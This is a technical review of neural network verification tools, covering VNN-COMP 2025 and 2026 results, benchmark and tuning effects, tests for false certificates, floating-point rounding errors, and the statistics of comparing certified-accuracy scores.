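The table gives the regular-track scores from Ladner and colleagues alongside those from the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The maximum score was 2,400 in 2026 and 1,600 in 2025.

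| Tool | Score 2026 | Instances solved | Of these, counted as proofs | Score 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 987.2 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | – |
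| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 593.3 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with 600 points out of 600 to Vibecheck's 574. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

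Bright solved more instances than NNV but scored lower because it supports fewer benchmarks. NeuralSAT finished fourth, behind PyRAT, because of penalties. It solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances but scored zero on them because the organisers rejected 86 of its answers. If it had left those 86 unanswered, it would have scored 1,814.7 points overall, about one more than PyRAT.

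The next table shows how many instances each tool solved on seven of the regular benchmarks, as proofs plus counterexamples. A dash means the organisers list no result.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 | 54 + 38 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 121 + 29 | 121 + 27 | 118 + 28 | 120 + 29 | 120 + 29 |
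| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 104 + 33 | 0 + 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 | 100 + 36 | 0 + 35 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 + 0 | 111 + 0 | 70 + 0 | 63 + 0 | – |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 + 36 | 0 + 22 | 0 + 1 | – | – |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 | 16 + 4 | 0 + 11 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries two forms of bound propagation, without branch-and-bound. Konstantin Kaulen entered it partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy. It solved 46% of all instances, including 149 of the 150 in malware classification, so the malware benchmark can hardly distinguish between the leading tools any more.

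The two best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both got the full 100 points on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's overall lead of 65 points therefore comes from the other 11, and 39 of those points come from the traffic signs benchmark. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples than Vibecheck, and no tool proved any property.

The choice of benchmarks decided who won in 2026. All 16 regular benchmarks from 2025 returned, two of them in new versions, and on those 16 Vibecheck has 1,592 points and α,β-CROWN 1,582. α,β-CROWN is 75 points ahead on the other eight, which are the new certified-training benchmark and seven from the 2025 extended track. Vibecheck's lead on the first 16 depends on one wrong answer by α,β-CROWN, which solved 59 of the 60 instances in a benchmark with hidden counterexamples and got the other one wrong. If α,β-CROWN had left that instance unanswered,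 it would have led on those 16 as well.

Several participants also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24, and for some of them it removed images that CROWN, the simplest part of its method, could already verify. Vibecheck still scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN on those seven (646 points to 644), but they account for half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT.

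ACT is a real case of tool C on the vision transformer benchmark. It finished tenth but reported proofs for all 200 instances, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark from 100 to 61.5. ACT's result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark excludes images with easily found counterexamples, which makes a wrong proof hard to notice.

### Comparing 2026 with 2025

α,β-CROWN's lead over the second tool shrank from 8.5% of the maximum score in 2025 to 2.7% in 2026, mainly because Vibecheck entered. NeuralSAT, second in 2025, was 619 points behind in 2026.

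The 2025 scores come in two versions because the organisers were unsure how strictly to check counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs and had the best score under the strict check, while α,β-CROWN scored 67.9. Under a slightly more tolerant check, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100 even though its answers had not changed. In the overall ranking, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

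A change in a verifier's score on the same benchmark from one year to the next may not reflect a change in the verifier, because the organisers draw new images each year and some sets may be easier than others. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. NeuralSAT went from 112 to 137 on the same benchmark, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. If those entries are correct, most of α,β-CROWN's apparent improvement could come from easier images. On Tiny ImageNet, NeuralSAT fell from 153 to 136 while α,β-CROWN went from 175 to 177.

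In 2023, Brix and colleagues suggested keeping one hard benchmark from each year and scoring it again in later years. Ladner and colleagues still list benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for future competitions.

### What the winner's margin means for a new network

The certified-training benchmark is the most relevant one for certifying an image classifier. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, four for CIFAR-10 and two for Tiny ImageNet, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks. The last column adds the unresolved images to the certified ones, which gives the most that any verifier could certify.

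| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

A better verifier could therefore change the results a lot at 2/255, and might even show that the wide network is the more robust one, but at 8/255 it could add at most slightly more than one percentage point.

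Kaulen drew ten images for each network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer and three that it had failed to settle. The resulting 60 instances had an average time limit of 360 seconds in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. If anything, this selection puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because images it had failed to settle make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the full test sets.

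The result is good evidence that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck are the first tools to try on a network of this kind. It doesn't show how many points of certified accuracy someone would lose by using PyRAT, because hard images are heavily over-represented. To estimate that loss, one would have to weight each of the four groups by its share of the test set. The overall margin of 65 points is even less informative about a new classifier, because it depends heavily on counterexamples for traffic-sign networks.

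The competition also provides little evidence about networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. Most of the image benchmarks use networks that a good verifier can at least partly handle, since a benchmark cannot rank the tools if they all time out on it.

### An assessment with default settings

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers independently of the competition. They collected 79 networks from the literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings. Five ran on a single CPU core and three on a GPU. For each network, they tested 100 images in the ℓ∞ norm with up to an hour per image, first at a radius of 0.012 (about 3/255) and then at eight others between 0.004 and 0.04. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

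No verifier was best on all instances. To measure how much each one adds to the others, König and colleagues imagine running several in parallel and stopping as soon as one succeeds, which is called a portfolio. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of instances lost by removing it:

s(V) − s(V without v).

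This measure can be misleading when two verifiers are alike. Suppose A and B solve the same 80 instances and C solves 10 others. Removing either A or B loses nothing, because the other still solves the same 80. A and B therefore each get a marginal contribution of 0 and C gets 10, although removing both A and B would leave a portfolio that solves only 10 of the 90 instances.

The Shapley value avoids this by adding the verifiers one at a time and averaging the gain from v over all possible orders:

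φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [s(v and the verifiers before it) − s(the verifiers before it)],

where n is the number of verifiers and the sum runs over all n! orders. For this kind of score there is a shortcut. In any order, the first verifier that can solve an instance gets the credit for it, and if k verifiers can solve it, each of them comes first equally often. So each gets 1/k of a point per instance. In the example, A and B get 40 each and C gets 10.

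The table compares the three GPU-based verifiers on ReLU networks at radius 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset. It gives each of the two measures as a share of that measure's total across the three verifiers. β-CROWN is one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN.

| | MNIST solved | Marginal | Shapley | CIFAR-10 solved | Marginal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2,332 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
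| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1,828 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,639 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

On MNIST, β-CROWN solves the most instances and has the highest Shapley value, but its marginal contribution is zero because the other two tools together solve every instance it solves. A high Shapley value therefore doesn't show that a tool solves instances the others can't. The value also depends on which other tools are compared. Adding an exact copy of A to the example above would lower A's value from 40 to 27.

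Combining verifiers brings only a modest gain once the best one for the dataset is known, although König and colleagues call the complementarity strong. The three GPU verifiers together solved 2,308 instances on MNIST, 61 more than β-CROWN alone, and 2,364 on CIFAR-10, 32 more than BaDNB alone. When two CPU verifiers split the hour equally, they solved 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for the better one alone, and 963 CIFAR-10 instances, compared with 915. Choosing the wrong verifier makes a much larger difference. Someone who picked BaDNB for its CIFAR-10 results would solve only about half as many MNIST instances as with β-CROWN.

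Much of this complementarity comes from software support, not from the algorithms. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on the MNIST networks were errors, such as unsupported network structures, rather than timeouts. Of β-CROWN's 253 failures, 251 were errors. Neurify, one of the CPU-based verifiers, failed on many networks because it couldn't read images stored with three dimensions. Either kind of failure leaves a user without an answer, but a developer could quickly fix an input format, so these results are weak evidence that the underlying methods have different strengths.

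Adjusting for hardware cost changed the results less than one might expect. A graphics-card machine cost about 47 times as much per hour as a small processor-based one, so König and colleagues also cut the time limit for the graphics-card verifiers by that factor, to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 MNIST instances. But on MNIST networks with tanh units, which apply a smooth function instead of a ReLU, the processor-based VeriNet solved 556 instances and β-CROWN solved 319.

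### Tuned by the authors or used as downloaded

König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition and got a different result. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN was best almost everywhere, and only VeriNet, which ran on a GPU in the competition, solved some instances that β-CROWN couldn't. They think the results most likely differ because the competition had only 17 networks for this kind of task, compared with their 79. Tuning could also explain the difference. Competition participants see the networks in advance, so they can fix unsupported formats and choose settings for each benchmark, whereas König and colleagues used the tools as they were.

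The organisers allow this tuning because it shows the maximum performance of each tool. Many of the best verifiers are collections of strategies with dozens of settings, and a bad choice can make a good method perform badly. A comparison at default settings partly measures how well the defaults suit the test networks. Participants have to fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances, which gives some protection against excessive tuning, although the networks usually stay the same.

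The argument for default settings is that no expert has already tuned the verifier for a new network. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that choosing good settings is hard without detailed knowledge of the tool. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results, so most people will run a slightly different program from the one that won.

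NeuralSAT came fourth, and its developers report that it needs no tuning, so a tool can do fairly well without tuning. The organisers publish only one run per tool, so it is unknown how much tuning helped the two leaders. Running every tool a second time with its default settings would show this, but would take about twice as much computation. The difference between the two scores would help anyone choosing a verifier. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as an aim for future competitions.

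Competition results are best used to draw up a shortlist of verifiers. Someone with a new network can run two or three of the leading tools on a random sample of its images, using default settings and a practical time limit, and count the proofs, counterexamples, timeouts and errors separately. If most of the results are errors, converting the network to a supported format will probably help more than a longer time limit.

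## Testing whether the certificates are correct

Choosing a verifier by the number of instances it solves makes sense only if its proofs are correct. A buggy verifier can "prove" false properties, which raises its competition score and the certified accuracy of any network that researchers check with it.

### Why a false certificate can count as a success

The competition requires evidence only from tools that report a violation, so a false certificate earns the same points as a correct one unless another participant finds a counterexample. Tools usually find one on easy instances, but on hard instances often nobody knows the right answer.

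In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the competition's vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

ACT's 200 proofs in 2026 come from the same benchmark. ACT compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which can reveal bugs, but its developers don't list the competition's version of SoundnessBench among the benchmarks they entered.

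Some tools in the competition don't aim for a proof on every instance. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proven if none of the outputs it finds violate it. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counts such an answer as a proof unless someone refutes it.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

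One way to test a verifier is to build instances with a known counterexample that attacks can't find. If the verifier certifies such an instance, it must be wrong. The counterexample has to be hidden because verifiers often run an attack first, and if the attack succeeds, they stop before running the verification code that needs testing.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks and transformers. The data didn't have to be realistic, so they used random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers with random labels from two classes. Each network had 20 inputs, and for ten of these they planted a counterexample by moving every value up or down by 98% to 100% of the allowed radius, which puts the point near a corner of the allowed region. They left the other ten without one so that developers couldn't assume every instance was non-robust.

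The training loss has two parts:

L = L_CEX + L_adv.

The first part of the loss trains the network to misclassify the planted points. For each point, it equals max(0, s_true − s_wrong + 0.01), where s_true and s_wrong are the scores of the true class and the planted wrong class. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. An ordinary classification loss would keep widening that lead, which would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

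The second part is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, which removes the counterexamples that PGD can find. The two parts conflict, and correcting the network on one attack's result often makes it fail again on an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attack results from the last 300 epochs, not just the newest.

Both measures were necessary. Replacing the first with an ordinary loss left, on average, at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of ten in four test settings, compared with 5.8 to 10 for the full method. Training on only the newest attack results left no hidden counterexamples.

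Finally, they attacked each planted instance with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

### Bugs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these instances for up to 100 seconds each. They tested two versions of Marabou and two ways of splitting into cases for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Two of the tools ran on fewer instances because they don't support the transformers.

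| Verifier | Instances | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

All the false certificates from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were for networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a small window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. Both tools compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. For networks where it doesn't, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. CNN7, the main architecture in CTBench, has no pooling layers, so this bug can't have affected its results.

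The two tools agreed on false certificates because they shared the faulty code. Agreement between verifiers is therefore good evidence only if they compute their bounds independently. SuperSimple, the basic tool in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

Marabou's false certificates were for the transformers and a network with tanh units. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the cause remains unknown. On the transformer instances without planted counterexamples, Marabou 2023 certified 100% while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified none, so it would have appeared far ahead in an ordinary benchmark.

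Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence than failing it. To see how sensitive the test is, Zhou and colleagues put deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the allowed region and the bounds inside the network. Shrinking the region by just over 2% is enough to exclude the planted counterexample, but on the four networks they tried, the first false certificate appeared only at 26% to 50%. Another bug made the verifier skip a random share of the cases in branch-and-bound, and that share had to reach at least 38% before a false certificate appeared.

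Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark works. The result also means that much smaller bugs can go unnoticed, probably because these networks are so hard to certify that slightly wrong bounds are still too loose to certify anything in 100 seconds.

### Instances known to be robust

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and build networks that are robust by design but hard to certify.

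One of Troxell and colleagues' designs uses pairs of ReLUs. Suppose the inputs to a pair are 1 + t and 1 − t, where t depends on the image and lies between −3 and 3. Each input can be negative, so each ReLU can output 0. But the two inputs always add up to 2, so the larger output is at least 1. If the true class's score is this larger output and every other class scores 0, the network is robust. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately allows both to be 0 at once, so it can't certify the network without further work. They make the instance harder by using up to 128 such pairs and taking the smallest of their scores.

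Another design stacks convolutional layers that each shrink any change to the input. A third uses a mixed-integer solver to compute a network's exact robust radius, then runs the verifier at a slightly smaller radius.

Some of the 225 instances are better proven than others. For 22 polynomial networks, the evidence is a numerical search from 50 starting points that found no change of class inside the region. The exact-radius instances depend on a solver that itself rounds numbers, which could matter when the tested radius is 99.99% of the computed one.

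Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per instance:

| Verifier | Certified | Wrongly called non-robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The paper attributes many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances. For example, some verifiers reported a counterexample at 99.9% of the exact radius.

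These instances can expose false counterexamples and show how much a verifier fails to prove, but they can't expose false certificates. A program that always answered "robust" would score 225 out of 225. A program that never certified anything would pass SoundnessBench, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

False certificates inflate certified accuracy, so they are a more serious error for that measure than false counterexamples, which can only lower it and which anyone can catch by running the network. Agate, which came last in the 2026 competition, had a bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. The organisers' check found them invalid, so the bug misled nobody about a network's robustness.

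Troxell and colleagues also tested some networks at a radius above the exact one, where a counterexample must exist. This revealed a false-certificate bug in a popular verifier that they don't name. When a certain preprocessing step was on, the verifier checked the wrong classes one by one but returned only the last result. So if class 3 could overtake the true class but class 9 couldn't, the verifier could report the network as robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

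The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark includes both networks known to have a counterexample and networks known to have none. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas, and encoded each as a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied. These networks have a single hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal bugs in other kinds of layer, such as the one in average pooling.

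### Rounding errors in verifiers

A verifier without such bugs can still issue a false certificate. Most verification methods treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. In that format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines.

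Rounding causes two problems. First, the verifier may round its own bounds in the wrong direction. Its developers can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Second, a certificate that is correct for the network in real arithmetic may not hold for the network people run, which also rounds. To cover that network too, the verifier has to bound the network's rounding errors and require a larger margin. If rounding can change the gap between two scores by up to 0.0001, a certified margin of 0.01 is safe, but one of 0.00001 is not.

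Troxell and colleagues cite two papers that exploit these errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which a complete verifier wrongly reported an ordinary trained network as robust. They concluded that verifiers must model floating-point arithmetic accurately or allow for its errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues designed weights for which rounding hides part of the network's behaviour from the verifier, and used them to conceal a backdoor. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

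The errors Jia and Rinard demonstrated can affect honest research, but only for images whose margin is close to zero. Zombori and colleagues' attack requires someone to build the network maliciously, so it matters most when one party certifies a network that another supplied.

Few competition tools advertise protection against rounding errors. PyRAT's developers do, but in 2026 they limited the claim to CPU runs, and their entry used a machine with a GPU. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. 64-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

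### Rounding errors in randomised smoothing

The proof for randomised smoothing assumes that the noise can take any real value, so that noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. But on a computer, the noise can take only finitely many values.

Suppose the noise came in multiples of 0.01, a much coarser grid than any real computer uses. The third decimal would then be 0 in every noisy copy of the value 0.500 and 5 in every noisy copy of 0.505. A base classifier that depends only on this digit could return A for every copy of the first value and B for every copy of the second. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the usual procedure would certify a radius of 1.91 around 0.500, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.005. The error probability α accounts only for unlucky samples, not for this mistake.

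Voráček and Hein showed in 2022 that smoothing in ordinary floating-point arithmetic has the same weakness, using classifiers built to exploit it. To fix it, they proposed drawing the noise from a suitable discrete distribution, and reported nearly the same speed and certificates as with the usual method. An ordinary network is unlikely to learn to read such digits, so published smoothing scores are probably not inflated by much. As with hidden backdoors, the danger is greater when the network comes from someone untrustworthy.

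### How the competition validates counterexamples

Rounding also affects the counterexamples used to show that a certificate is false. The 2025 competition scores come in two versions because the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The more tolerant version accepts counterexamples that miss a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The table shows Kaulen and colleagues' counts of wrong answers in the regular track under each version. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either.

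| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A difference of one millionth in the tolerance changed 433 proofs from accepted to errors, 382 of them from SobolBox. We can't tell from these counts how many of the proofs were really false, since some of the extra counterexamples may be artefacts of the tolerance.

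Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the allowed inputs changes the problem. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and its margin is 1.00001 − x. The smallest margin is 0.00001, at x = 1, so the network is robust. If the organisers allowed inputs to exceed the limit by 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is negative. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another refuted it with a counterexample that is valid only because of the tolerance.

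The 2026 rules therefore require every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that reported a proof gets the penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise anyone who reported a proof.
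- Otherwise, the counterexample counts as wrong.

In the example above, a tool that submits x = 1 gets full points because the margin there is only 0.00001, even though the network is robust. A tool that proves the property also gets full points. Under this rule, a near-miss counterexample doesn't lead to a penalty for a correct proof, but a false proof also goes unpenalised unless someone finds a counterexample that works exactly on the organisers' machine.

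The same tolerance also affects networks differently depending on the scale of their scores. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it makes every margin 1,000 times smaller, so many more points count as near misses. A tolerance relative to the typical size of the scores would avoid this.

The organisers have no comparable check for proofs. In their 2025 report, Kaulen and colleagues say that requiring proofs from the tools is a long-term goal. Some verifiers can already produce proofs that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach is tied to a specific verifier and can't test most others.

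### What to publish with a certified accuracy

Authors should give the exact version of the verifier and of the libraries that compute its bounds, because one version may issue false certificates where another doesn't. Marabou 2023 issued ten false certificates on the tanh network, while Marabou 2024 issued none. Knowing the version also helps readers check whether a bug discovered later affects an old result.

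Papers should also state the numerical precision, the type of processor, and whether the verifier allows for rounding in its own calculations and in the network's. Publishing the certified lower bound on each image's margin would let readers count the certificates with margins small enough for rounding to matter.

Authors should attack every certified image within the certified radius, using the network as it will be deployed, and report how many attacks succeed. Comparing overall percentages is not enough. If 60% of images are certified and 70% withstand the attack, some of the certified images may still be among the 30% that failed. For a deterministic certificate, even one successful attack shows that something is wrong. The cause may be a bug, a rounding error or a mistake such as applying the radius to normalised pixel values. For smoothing, rare successes are possible because each certificate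 can be wrong with probability up to α.

The certificates may be false even if no attack succeeds, since 5,000 steps of PGD failed to find the counterexamples in SoundnessBench. If the network has unusual layers, it is also worth running the verifier on small networks with the same layers and a known counterexample.

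## Deciding whether a difference between two scores is real

Even if every certificate is correct, one method can beat another by luck. The test images may happen to suit it, or its training run may have gone unusually well. Researchers can estimate the size of these effects, and many published leads are smaller than the differences luck alone could produce.

### How much a score depends on the test images

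The test images are a sample of all the images that someone might want to classify, so a certified accuracy is an estimate. If a network certifies a share p of n randomly drawn images, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest at a certified accuracy of 50%:

| Test images | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
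| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |

The margin of error narrows towards either end of the scale. At 94%, a typical score on MNIST, it is ±0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images. The formula fails at 0%, where it gives a margin of zero. If a verifier could certify 3% of all images, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Each 0% in the SoK's deterministic test, which used 100 images, is therefore compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

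Small samples are most common on ImageNet. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. On the ImageNet leaderboard at ℓ2 radius 1.0, the methods in third to eighth place score between 43% and 45%. If each score comes from a separate sample of 500 images, the difference between any two has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the scores don't show which of these methods is better.

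The gap at the top of that table is larger, with DensePure at 67.0% and the denoising method of Carlini and colleagues at 54.3%. We can narrow down the sample sizes from the scores. With 500 images, every score is a multiple of 0.2%. DensePure's 67.0% and its 42.2% at radius 2.0 are both multiples of 0.2%, and 42.2% can't come from 100 images. Carlini and colleagues' 54.3% and 29.5% can't come from 500 images, but they could come from 1,000. If the samples were 500 and 1,000 images, the 12.7-point gap has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so DensePure's lead is too large to be sampling error. A larger sample would be hard to get because DensePure takes 36 minutes per image, or about 300 hours for 500 images.

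### Comparing methods on the same images

These margins for differences apply to methods tested on separate samples. Testing two methods on the same images can give a much more precise comparison, because many images are easy for both or hard for both and provide no evidence about which method is better.

Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks could certify each test image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, all six certified 2,268 images, compared with about 18 if the networks failed independently. All six failed on 5,206 images, compared with an expected 766. Failures also overlap across architectures. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the IBP-trained CNN5 and CNN7 both failed on 526 images, where independent failures would give 48. Mao and colleagues think that some images are intrinsically harder to certify.

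Their counts also show how often two networks disagree. If k of the six networks certify an image, k(6 − k) of the 15 pairs disagree about it. The fourth column below shows this disagreement averaged over all pairs, and the last two show the margin for a difference between two scores.

| Setting | No network certifies | All six certify | Average disagreement of a pair | Margin, same images | Margin, separate images |
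|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.3 | 452 | 9,180 | 163 | ±0.25 points | ±0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 2,350 | 4,311 | 1,509 | ±0.8 points | ±1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 5,206 | 2,268 | 1,120 | ±0.7 points | ±1.3 points |

Using the same images roughly halves the margin on CIFAR-10. TAPS's 15-image lead over IBP on MNIST is still within the margin, while MTL-IBP's 8.4-point lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is about ten times the margin. These margins are averages, and two similar methods may disagree on fewer images, which would make their margin smaller. But for a typical pair, the CIFAR-10 test set is too small to establish a lead of half a point.

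### A paired test on 100 images

McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the images on which two methods disagree. If neither method were better, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one. The test gives the probability that fair coin tosses, one per image, would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Take the SoK's finding that IBP can beat CROWN on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On FCNNc, IBP certified 30 of the 100 images and CROWN certified 22. If the two verifiers had used separate images, the difference of eight points would have a margin of ±12 and show nothing. They used the same images, so the answer depends on the overlap:

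| Only IBP certifies | Only CROWN certifies | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 4 | 7.7% |

The last row is the worst case for IBP. Only 34 images withstood the attack, and IBP certified 30 of them, so CROWN certified at most four others. On CNNb, 39 images withstood the attack, of which IBP certified 35 and CROWN certified 20. The worst case is a split of 19 to 4, which has a probability of 0.3%. The finding therefore holds on CNNb however much the two sets of certified images overlap, and it is likely but not certain on FCNNc.

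Anyone with the result for each image could run the exact test in a minute, which is a good reason to publish those results. When certifying the whole test set would take too long, it is also a good reason to use a fixed list of images, because most of the benefit of pairing disappears if two papers each use their own random sample of 500.

### Seeds and the best of several runs

A paired test on images compares two trained networks, which is not quite the same as comparing two training methods. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting weights and the random order of the training images, so the same method produces a different network and a different score when the seed changes.

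CTBench's main results come from one fixed seed, but an appendix gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Main result | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
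| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.49% | 0.18 |

The main results put MTL-IBP seven images ahead of SABR and 13 ahead of IBP, but the other columns don't support either lead. Averaging over the seeds moves STAPS from fifth place to first and puts IBP ahead of SABR. The difference between the means of MTL-IBP and IBP is 0.24 points, with a margin of roughly ±0.6, and that margin is itself uncertain because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The only safe conclusion about certified accuracy at this radius is that CROWN-IBP, at least as CTBench trained it, is behind the other five.

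Reporting the best of several runs, as earlier papers on certified training did with three seeds, raises a score without improving the method. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With the spreads in the table, that adds about 0.15 points for MTL-IBP and 0.5 for SABR. Even when every method is reported this way, the comparison unfairly favors methods whose results vary more. The increase also grows with the number of runs, to about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of a hundred.

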